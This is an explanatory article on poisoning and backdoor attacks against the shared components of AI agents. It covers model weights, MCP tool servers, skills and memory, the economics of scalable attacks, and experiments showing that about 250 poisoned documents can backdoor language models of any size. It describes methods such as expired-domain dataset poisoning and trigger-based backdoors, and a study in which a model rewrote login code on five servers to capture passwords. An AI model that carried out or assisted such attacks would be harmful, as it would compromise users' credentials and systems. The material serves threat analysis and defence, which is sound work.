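# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on the shared components of AI agents

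## The outside parts an AI agent depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending email. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions. People who run an agent very rarely build all of it themselves. They download a model that somebody else trained, install packages from public catalogues (registries), and add tools and written instructions that strangers have published. These outside parts and the channels that deliver them make up the agent's supply chain.

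Poisoning and backdoor attacks target an agent's supply chain, the outside parts it depends on. An attacker alters a part before it reaches the user, and the agent then does something its owner never asked for. These attacks scale because many agents share the same parts. One alteration can reach many victims with little extra work, whereas a targeted intrusion takes separate work for each.

### One coding agent, part by part

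A developer who wants an agent to fix bugs in a company's code might download an openly released model and run it on a local machine. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, don't download a model because theirs is hosted, but they add the other outside parts in much the same way.

The first download is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. They come from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The original developer controls the weights, but many other people may have handled the copy on the hub. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists as possible sources of tampering anyone who trained the model further, merged it with another, or compressed it for smaller machines, as well as a compromised distribution service. The agent relies on the weights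 for every decision about which file to open or which command to run. The weights also come with small files, such as the template that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and a change to one of these files can alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

The model's weights are learned from training data that our developer never sees. The model's maker chooses the data, but much of it comes from other people, and an outsider who gets text into it has some influence over what the model learns. That influence is already in the weights by the time the agent runs.

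An agent also depends on software packages, both those its harness uses and those the agent installs as it works. A package's maintainer, or anyone who takes over the maintainer's account, can change the next version. A package runs with the rights of the program that loads it, so a hostile one can do harm without influencing the model.

Next the developer connects some tool servers, programs that offer tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), a server can offer data to read, functions to run and reusable prompts. The model picks a tool by reading its description, which the server's operator writes. The operator therefore controls both the tool's code and text that goes straight into the model's context, and can change either after the user has approved the server. Anthropic checks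 servers against listing criteria before adding them to its directory but "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". Even a server with an honest operator can pass on hostile material if it fetches outside content.

A skill, a newer kind of component, is an installable folder that gives an agent instructions for a task. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), it holds an instruction file and, optionally, scripts, a setup program and a list of packages the scripts need. The instruction file explains when to use the skill and how to build the command that runs it. The agent fills in the missing values, the harness runs the command with the user's privileges, and the output goes back into the model's context. Anyone can browse third-party skills on registries such as ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP, which *MalSkills* (2026)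 compares to the registries for tool servers. Unlike authors who use older package registries, skill authors have no lock files to fix each dependency to an exact version and no automatic checks for versions with known flaws.

A skill's author shares whatever authority the user has given the agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) found that harnesses that check a skill's origin use it only to grant trust, never to withhold it. One harness, OpenClaw, has a setting that lets programs inside an installed skill run without asking the user.

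The developer probably also uses a code editor with extensions. In Visual Studio Code, an extension can do anything the editor can, including reading and writing files, making network requests and starting other programs. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* describes a dialog, present since version 1.97, where users confirm that they trust a new publisher before its extension gets this access.

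The last two parts, instruction files and stored memory, are easy to overlook because they look like the user's own. Instruction files hold standing rules for the agent. A project can include its own, so anybody with permission to change the project can change what every colleague's agent reads. Stored memory consists of notes the agent writes for itself, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into each session. Outsiders seldom have direct access to these notes, but the agent may record things from web pages and documents that outsiders wrote. Anthropic describes both instruction files and memory as "context, not enforced configuration". The model will usually follow them, but it may ignore either a safety rule or a malicious instruction in an instruction file.

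The common weakness is that agents trust by default. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks the sources an agent should obey: the developer first, then the operator, then the user, and last the surroundings, meaning web pages, documents and tool results. In practice, most agents give material from the surroundings much more authority than this ranking does.

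### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and injections

Data poisoning means placing chosen material in the data a model learns from or retrieves to change the model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, limits the term to training data in its glossary, though the same document describes "knowledge base poisoning" of the documents a system retrieves. The wider sense is more useful for agents because they retrieve so much information.

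A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger could be a phrase, a topic or a date. NIST adds that it must be rare in normal use, because otherwise people would notice the backdoor. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but each can occur without the other. Poisoned data may only make a model perform worse, and someone who controls the weights can install a backdoor without poisoning any data.

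Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly follows instructions contained in material it reads. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. When a third party plants the instructions in a web page or an email, NIST calls the attack indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the agent's user.

Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. A policy, in this sense, gives the probability of each thing the system might do next, given its situation:

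$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here $a$ is the output or action, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The situation $s$ has four parts: the current input in the conversation ($x$), the environment of tool descriptions and retrieved documents ($e$), persistent memory or configuration ($m$), and the state of the harness and its rules ($h$). The trigger function $T$ equals 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system follows the attacker's policy, $p_{\text{mal}}$, when $T = 1$ and the normal policy, $p_{\text{benign}}$, when $T = 0$. Experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. This rate is roughly the probability that $p_{\text{mal}}$ assigns to that behaviour.

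The attacker wants the upper branch to work, the lower branch to behave like a clean model, and $T$ almost never to equal 1 by accident. An ordinary benchmark therefore nearly always tests the lower branch, and a good score is weak evidence that no upper branch exists. $T$ also depends on all four ingredients, so the trigger might be the presence of a particular tool or something that builds up over several turns. Testing the model in a bare chat window leaves most of $e$, $m$ and $h$ empty, so it can't show that the same model is safe inside an agent.

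The attacker's rule in the formula can be stored outside the model weights $\theta$. A malicious line in the agent's memory or a tampered skill can produce the same two-branched behaviour even when the weights are clean.

### Five compromises that look alike

Suppose a stranger obtains a cloud access key that was stored on the developer's laptop. The logs show that the agent's process opened the file containing the key and then made a web request. At least five explanations fit the logs so far. The repairs in the table are based on Matsuoka.

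| Kind of compromise | Where the cause sits | Evidence that would identify it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor learned in training | Weights, or an add-on to them | The model's lineage; comparison with a clean copy; recovery of the trigger | Replace the weights and withdraw models derived from them |
| Persistent instruction | Memory, or a store of documents the agent retrieves | Records of where each entry came from and when the agent read it | Rebuild the store from entries of known origin |
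| Altered skill or tool | Skill folder, tool description or other harness setting | Differences from the version somebody reviewed | Uninstall it, rebuild the runtime, change every credential within reach |
| Passing prompt injection | An email, web page or tool result in the current session | The session transcript and the document itself | Clear the session and quarantine the document |
| Ordinary malware | A package, an installer or the code that loads a model | The code and the system's record of what it ran | Remove it, rebuild the runtime, change credentials |

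A developer who misdiagnoses the source of an attack can waste work on a fix that leaves the attack in place. If the cause is a line in memory, a replacement model will read the same line, and wiping the memory does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

Some evidence is also much harder to get. Malware is the easiest to find, because existing tools for checking software can often detect it. Suspect model weights are the hardest to check, because an investigator may have no clean copy to compare them with, and nobody has a reliable way to identify a hidden policy by examining the weights. Chu points out that memory poisoning is hard to detect because planting the content looks like a normal write, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains both.

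Chu also formally argues that a check in one place misses an attack in another. Chu divides an agent into layers whose attack surfaces do not overlap. If a defence reads only one layer and the attacker puts the payload only in another, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so its chance of detecting anything does not change. The proof is sound, but it comes close to restating its assumptions, and real attacks often cross layers. The practical point is still right, and people do forget that a matching checksum on the weights is no evidence that the skills folder is safe.

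The five kinds can also turn into one another. For example, an injection becomes persistent when the agent copies it into its memory. A single skill can carry two attacks, one in its written instructions and one in its scripts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) count these as distinct because the first depends on the model following text and the second on a machine running code. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) separates a malicious skill from a harmless skill that fetches a hostile document. It adds a third case in which the agent writes a bad skill for itself through error or manipulation, so there may be no malicious author to find.

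Specialists disagree about borderline cases too. Truong-Le and colleagues had two team members independently sort 159 attacks into eight classes by cause, and the two agreed on 79% of them. Little work seems to have gone into the last column of the table. Of the 452 safeguards in the team's final collection, which drew on 98 sources, 14 were for repairing a compromised system and 2 were for recovering after an incident. The great majority aimed to prevent or detect attacks.

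### Why permissions decide the damage

A model's output is only text until the harness acts on it. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored agent to steal a secret: the system can reach the secret, the trigger fires, the agent has the authority to act, a route out is open, and the attacker can receive what is sent. A backdoored model on a machine with no network connection, for example, cannot send anything out. In a chat window, a backdoored model can still write something misleading that a person might act on. With a command line, cloud credentials and write access to shared storage, the same model could delete a company's files.

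Malware in a package is a partial exception. It can act without going through the model or using the harness's tools, so what it can do depends on the limits the operating system imposes.

It therefore matters who enforces a permission. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. It also asks before its file tools leave the folder where it started. But this boundary is only a request for approval, and Anthropic warns that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. In the default mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A hard limit requires sandboxing, which restricts commands at the operating-system level, and the user has to switch it on. OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default, as Matsuoka found in its documentation in August 2026.

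The same altered skill would do different amounts of harm on different laptops, because the people who installed it have chosen, often without much thought, how much the attacker's instruction can do.

### How strong is the evidence?

Research on these attacks mixes laboratory demonstrations, bug reports, real break-ins and speculation, and headlines tend to run them together. Matsuoka sorts the evidence into four levels:

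- Level A is a controlled experiment. Researchers build the attack on purpose and measure how well it works.
- Level B is an observation of a real system. An unmodified product or a released model shows behaviour that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent or how common the problem is.
- Level C is a confirmed incident: a deployed component that proves to be malicious, or real damage outside a laboratory.
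- Level D is a hypothesis, a claim about somebody's capability or motive with no reproducible observation behind it.

The letters are labels, not a ranking. A careful Level A experiment can explain more about how an attack works than a poorly recorded Level C incident. Only the incident shows that someone has actually carried out the attack, and neither shows how often such attacks happen.

The levels apply to single steps of an attack. Malicious skills in public registries are at Level C. Backdoors learned in an agent's weights are at Level A. Experimenters have built them repeatedly, but Matsuoka, reviewing sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public forensic confirmation of one in a released model. A review of public sources would miss a backdoor that nobody has discovered or that somebody has kept secret. If every step of a long attack has happened somewhere, each step is feasible, but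 the whole attack reaches Level C only when all the steps have happened in one real event.

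## 2010 to 2025: why attacks that reach many victims cost less for each

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that, for attackers who want money, most people are not worth the expense of an individual attack. Although Herley was not writing about AI agents, his theory helps explain why somebody might tamper with a package that thousands of agents install rather than break into one company.

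### How costs grow with the number of victims

Let $C(N)$ be the total cost of attacking $N$ users. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a fuller statement of the theory, calls an attack scalable if

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N),$$

which means that doubling the number of victims adds very little to the bill. All other attacks are non-scalable, or targeted, and their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims: $C(N) \propto N$. Viruses are scalable, and so is mass phishing, where fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links. Anything that takes human work for each victim is not. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

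For the same money, a targeted attack reaches far fewer people than a bulk one. Herley took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumed that the spammer just broke even. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people for the same amount, about 900,000 times fewer. To make up the difference, the targeted attacker has to succeed more often, take more from each victim, or both. In an experiment that Herley cites, targeted phishing emails worked 72% of the time and generic ones 16%. That is only 4.5 times the success rate, so the targeted attacker also has to find people with far more to steal.

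### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker can alter a shared component for $20,000 and then spends 5 cents per victim collecting and sorting the data that comes back. Breaking into machines one at a time would instead cost $500 each.

| Victims | Shared component, total | Shared component, per victim | Targeted intrusions, total | Targeted intrusions, per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
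| 10 | $20,000.50 | $2,000.05 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $20,050 | $20.05 | $500,000 | $500 |
| 2,000 | $20,100 | $10.05 | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $25,000 | $0.25 | $50,000,000 | $500 |

Targeted intrusions are cheaper below about 40 victims. Beyond that, attacking the shared component is cheaper, and the difference grows with the number of victims because going from 1,000 to 2,000 costs only another $50.

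A cheap attack can still lose money, though. Herley's condition for a profit-seeking attacker is

$$E\{G\} - C > 0,$$

where $E\{G\}$ is the average gain over all attacks, including the failures, and $C$ covers everything the attacker spends, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Suppose the average victim of the altered component yields 30 cents, since most yield nothing. Each one then contributes 25 cents after expenses, and the attacker needs 80,000 victims to recover the original $20,000. If the work per victim rises from 5 cents to 30 cents, the attack loses money at any size. A defender who can add even a small cost for each victim may therefore do more good than one who makes the first break-in somewhat harder.

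### Rare victims are hard to find

A targeted attacker who spends $500 on each attempt needs victims who yield more than $500 on average. Such people exist, but the attacker can't easily tell in advance who will fall for the attack and whose money can be extracted.

Herley treats this as a problem of false alarms. Call the share of worthwhile targets in the population $d$, and suppose the attacker has some signal, such as a job title or postcode, that is $R$ times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a target with the signal is worthwhile is

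$$P(\text{worthwhile} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{d}{d + (1-d)/R}.$$

Herley gives the example of a signal that is right 90% of the time when 1 target in 100 is worthwhile, and calculates that the same signal is right only 0.09% of the time when 1 in 100,000 is worthwhile. The second figure should be about 0.9%. The paper uses the approximation $P \approx dR$, where $P$ is the chance that a flagged target is worthwhile, $d$ is the share of all targets that are worthwhile, and $R$ is how many times more likely the signal is to flag a worthwhile target than any other. This approximation works only when $P$ is small, and 90% is not small. In the full formula, 90% at 1 in 100 requires $R = 891$, which gives about 0.9% at 1 in 100,000. Herley's conclusion still holds, because the attacker must now pursue more than a hundred flagged people to find one worthwhile target.

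Signals that strong are also hard to find. If 1 target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker can afford 20 attempts for each success, the signal has to be about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Herley notes that mammograms, after decades of research, have a ratio of only about 14.5. Medical researchers can learn from many known cases, but an attacker has to find many rare victims before learning what they have in common.

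One way out is to attack everybody and skip the selection. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when that pays:

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the cost of one attempt and $G$ is the net gain from a success. If 1% of people are worthwhile targets, the net gain from a success must be 99 times the cost of an attempt. The scammers of the title mix the two approaches. They send everyone a first email, which costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. An absurd story about Nigeria puts off sceptical people, so the scammers spend their time on the people most likely to pay.

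Thieves who got into an account also had trouble getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves relied on "money mules", who accept a stolen transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers, and according to Herley, thieves were short of mules rather than passwords. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

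### What holds wide attacks back

An attack on millions of people is easy to notice, so it alerts defenders and shows other criminals that there is money to be made. As more criminals join in, the supply of stolen passwords and hijacked machines grows and the price falls. Herley expects everyone to defend against these attacks, since everyone receives them, and thinks the attacks that defenders can safely neglect are mostly targeted ones.

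Backdoors might help a widespread attack avoid notice. An altered component with a rare trigger can sit in a hundred thousand agents and misbehave in only a few of them. But this concealment limits the attacker's gains, because agents in which the backdoor stays inactive bring in nothing.

The theory covers only attackers who want money. A spy, a vandal or somebody with a political cause may be satisfied with access alone and may accept losses that would ruin a thief. A government that wants to reach one company, for instance, could tamper with a component that thousands of companies use and ignore the rest. The profit condition does not rule this out, so it is little reassurance to an organisation with political or military enemies.

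### Shared components undo the benefits of variety

Users are safer when they are vulnerable to different attacks than when one attack works on all of them. Herley imagined an attacker who is fairly good at picking targets and whose most profitable strategy reaches 34% of the worthwhile ones. If the same targets fall into 20 groups that each need their own attack, the best strategy reaches only about 2%, because worthwhile targets are sparser within each group and the attacker has to be choosier. A popular agent component has the opposite effect, because it exposes users who otherwise have little in common to the same attack.

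Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, applied a similar measure to cryptographic systems, the number of people an attacker can affect with each stolen secret key. If everyone relies on one authority to vouch for identities, stealing its key exposes them all. In a "web of trust", users vouch for one another instead. The largest connected group in one such network had 39,796 keys in 2009, and the best-connected key had direct signatures from 965 others, so stealing it would affect roughly 2.4% of the group. In some designs, an attacker gains nothing until they have stolen several keys, and then gains everything at once.

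Agent components probably span much of this range. A package inside a popular harness is close to the single authority, while a skill with thirty users is more like an ordinary member of the web of trust. Until recently, attackers had little economic reason to target such a skill.

### Language models make individual attention cheaper

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that this was about to change. In their account attackers have had to choose between depth, meaning a lot of effort on one rich target, and breadth, meaning a generic attack on millions of poor ones. Language models might allow both. They used a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

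$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit} \times \text{number affected}) - \text{cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit}$$

A program with 10 million users is harder to attack than one with 10,000, but not 1,000 times harder, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Models could lower the cost of finding flaws in obscure programs. They could also make each exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw) more profitable by identifying what is valuable on each victim's machine, instead of doing the same thing to everyone.

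The team tested the second idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so a model was worth the extra cost only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each employee's correspondence as a whole and identified one who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could exploit. Running that search over all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

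For obscure software, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, including 3 of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. With so few users per extension, an attacker would have to make at least nine cents from each user to cover the search, not counting the human checking or the work of building an attack, which the model could not do.

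In another experiment, the researchers gave the model control of five web servers that ran different programs, written in four programming languages. Given the same instructions each time, the model changed the login code on all five to capture passwords, and it successfully restarted four. A human attacker would have needed to study each program separately, which Herley would have classed as non-scalable work. The model did this work without human help for each victim.

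Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but would not stay that way. By then GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch, and it was better at finding the Enron passwords. They also argued that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This seems to underestimate the effect of mistakes, since 35 of the 54 reports in their own extension test were wrong and someone had to check them to find out which.

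### How much of the distinction is left

The 2025 paper's assumption that models were not yet good at attacking well-defended software is out of date. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" and reports that it can combine several flaws into a complete attack. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against assuming that a reliable chain of exploits now costs only the computing time, and adds that defenders also save money when models find flaws and draft fixes.

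Phishing has changed the most. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a tool researched its targets online and wrote each of them a personal email. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), people clicked on 54% of these emails, about the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. The 2024 study had only 101 participants, so the percentages are rough. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating each email at $0.002 to $0.004. That is still hundreds of times what the 2010 spammer earned per message, so personalised emails would have been too expensive for that business, but it is negligible for an attacker trying to get into a company. Hetzel and colleagues suspect for this reason that Herley's view of personalisation may no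 longer hold.

A project reported by Anthropic directly tests Herley's profit condition. Agents examined 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In simulation, they found two with unknown flaws and took $3,694. For one of the models, GPT-5, the whole search cost $3,476, so each attempt cost about $1.22 and each success earned about $1,847. By the 2012 formula, attacking every target is profitable at these prices if more than 1 in about 1,510 is worthwhile, and the actual figure was 1 in 1,425. The attack therefore made a small profit after covering the cost of every failure, without any skill at choosing targets. Smart contracts are an unusually easy case, however, because the attacker obtains money directly.

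When attempts are this cheap, it matters much less that worthwhile victims are rare and hard to find. If an attempt costs a hundredth of what it did and a success brings in the same amount, attacking everyone is profitable when 1 target in 10,000 is worthwhile, rather than 1 in 100. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) concludes that small and medium-sized firms no longer need to be individually valuable to receive an attack written for them.

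The total cost of separate intrusions still grows with every victim, however. Suppose that models cut the cost of the invented $500 intrusion to $5. Breaking into 100,000 machines one by one then costs $500,000, against $25,000 through the shared component. The number of victims above which the shared component is cheaper rises from about 40 to about 4,000. An attacker with fewer targets than that would now do better to attack them individually, and many more people become worth attacking this way. So Herley's distinction still describes how costs grow, but it no longer gives ordinary users much reason to think that nobody will single them out.

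Some of the limits Herley described have little to do with the attacker's labour. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) agreed that the size of a ransom depends much more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. Decoys may also remain useful. Herley proposed filling the world with "phantom targets" that waste an attacker's effort, and *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an AI attacker that has a fixed budget and must decide which machines are real.

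### Whether defences can keep up with more attackers

If attempts become cheap, defenders will face more of them, and they will differ from one another more than the copies of a virus do. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asked how much extra defence this calls for. Suppose an attacker must get past $n$ defences, each of which fails with probability $p$, and that there are $N$ independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

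$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

Each added defence multiplies an attempt's chance of success by $p$, so protection grows exponentially with the number of defences. If ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a breach. To keep the risk at that level against 5,000 attempts, the defender needs only eight or nine more defences of the same quality.

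Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. The defender then has to detect the intruder in time. If each of 15 defences takes 20 attempts on average to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, 100,000 separate attackers together have less than a 5% chance of even one success. Doubling the number of defences lowers that chance to around 1 in 100 million.

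This is encouraging, but it depends on the defences failing independently, and Lohn presents the models as simplifications. The model also concerns many attacks on one target. For a shared component, that target is the maintainer's account or the registry, and a breach there affects everyone downstream. The users' defences may then fail together. If a company has several checks that all accept whatever a trusted publisher releases, a hijacked release passes them all, and they count as a single defence in Lohn's formula.

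## 2017 to 2026: how much training data an attacker must control

A model's training data is a shared component too, because poisoning it once can affect every agent built on the model. The difficulty of the attack depends on how much poisoned text the attacker needs. Experiments in 2025 found that, for simple backdoors at least, success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously expressed the amount needed as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because they train on so much text.

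### From dishonest suppliers to expired websites

Training a neural network was already expensive in 2017, so many people paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded someone else's trained network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do to such a customer. In their scenario, the customer keeps some test data private and rejects any network that scores below a target. The supplier therefore has to deliver a network that does well on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when a trigger is present.

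Mixing altered examples into the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. One network that Gu and colleagues trained recognised American road signs, but read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might. The backdoor partly survived, and accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture. A customer who adapts a downloaded model to a new task can therefore inherit its backdoor.

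A supplier who runs the training can poison as much of the data as they like, but an outsider can only put material on the internet and hope somebody trains on it. Hundreds of papers had studied poisoning by 2023, but most assumed the attacker could change the training set.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could control part of a large image dataset. The publishers of these datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and leave each user to download the images. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can choose what later users download from it. For $60 a year, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

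The researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. An attacker might need to control less than 0.01% of a dataset. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on that copy misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time.

Text has a similar weakness because model makers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site. A malicious edit captured in a copy stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English articles in a copy, though bans and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

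The team also searched two of the image datasets for signs that somebody had already used expired domains in this way, and found none. After they reported the problem, the publishers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed. Checking the hashes catches tampering, but it also rejects the many images that websites have only resized or re-encoded. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, and nearly all the rest were presumably harmless.

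### Why a percentage made large models look safe

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, its maker trains it to be an assistant on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, including refusals of harmful requests. Outsiders can much more easily plant text in the pretraining data, but this is useful to them only if the text's effect on the model survives post-training.

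Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether it does. They pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which they had poisoned 0.1%, and then put the models through post-training. The models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Four separate attacks tried to make a model:

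- write gibberish when it saw a trigger
- repeat its private instructions when it saw a trigger
- comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger
- prefer one product, or one false fact, over another, with no trigger at all

All the attacks except the one on harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. Safety training overwrote that one, although the trigger still made the models' replies incoherent. The gibberish attack was the most robust and worked even when 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

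Zhang and colleagues thought that an attacker could plausibly control 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they drew on, so an attacker who can alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control nearly 0.3% of the dataset.

But a fixed percentage becomes a lot of text as models grow. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so a model ten times the size needs ten times the data. If an attacker needs a share $\varepsilon$ of $D$ training tokens, and each poisoned document contains $\ell$ tokens, the number of documents is

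$$n = \frac{\varepsilon D}{\ell}.$$

The table shows this calculation for documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the 2025 experiments. The last row is for a hypothetical larger dataset.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.001% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 1,550 | 0.00016% |
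| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | 60,000 | 0.000004% |

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data the attacker controls, an attacker who could manage the first row could not manage the last, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of text.

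### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the training data. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

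The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour, which they took from Zhang and colleagues, because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity, which describes how surprising a piece of text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

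$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Sensible prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, and a random string of tokens scores very high. Souly and colleagues compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

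With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The models learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

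That is the share for the 13-billion-parameter model. The same 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, a share 22 times as large, with similar results. At 0.001%, the percentage rule gives too few documents for the smallest model (71, when 100 failed) and too many for the largest (1,550, when 250 were enough).

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so it could not have detected a modest change in the number required. That threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents and could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, the threshold would have risen more than twentyfold, which the results rule out.

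The 2024 results are consistent with this when converted from percentages to token counts. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion training tokens. Their gibberish attack worked when 0.001% of those, or a million tokens, were poisoned, but poisoning 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed and the 2024 models had also gone through post-training, but the threshold in both sets of experiments was between 100,000 and a million tokens.

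### Switching languages, and poisoning the later stages

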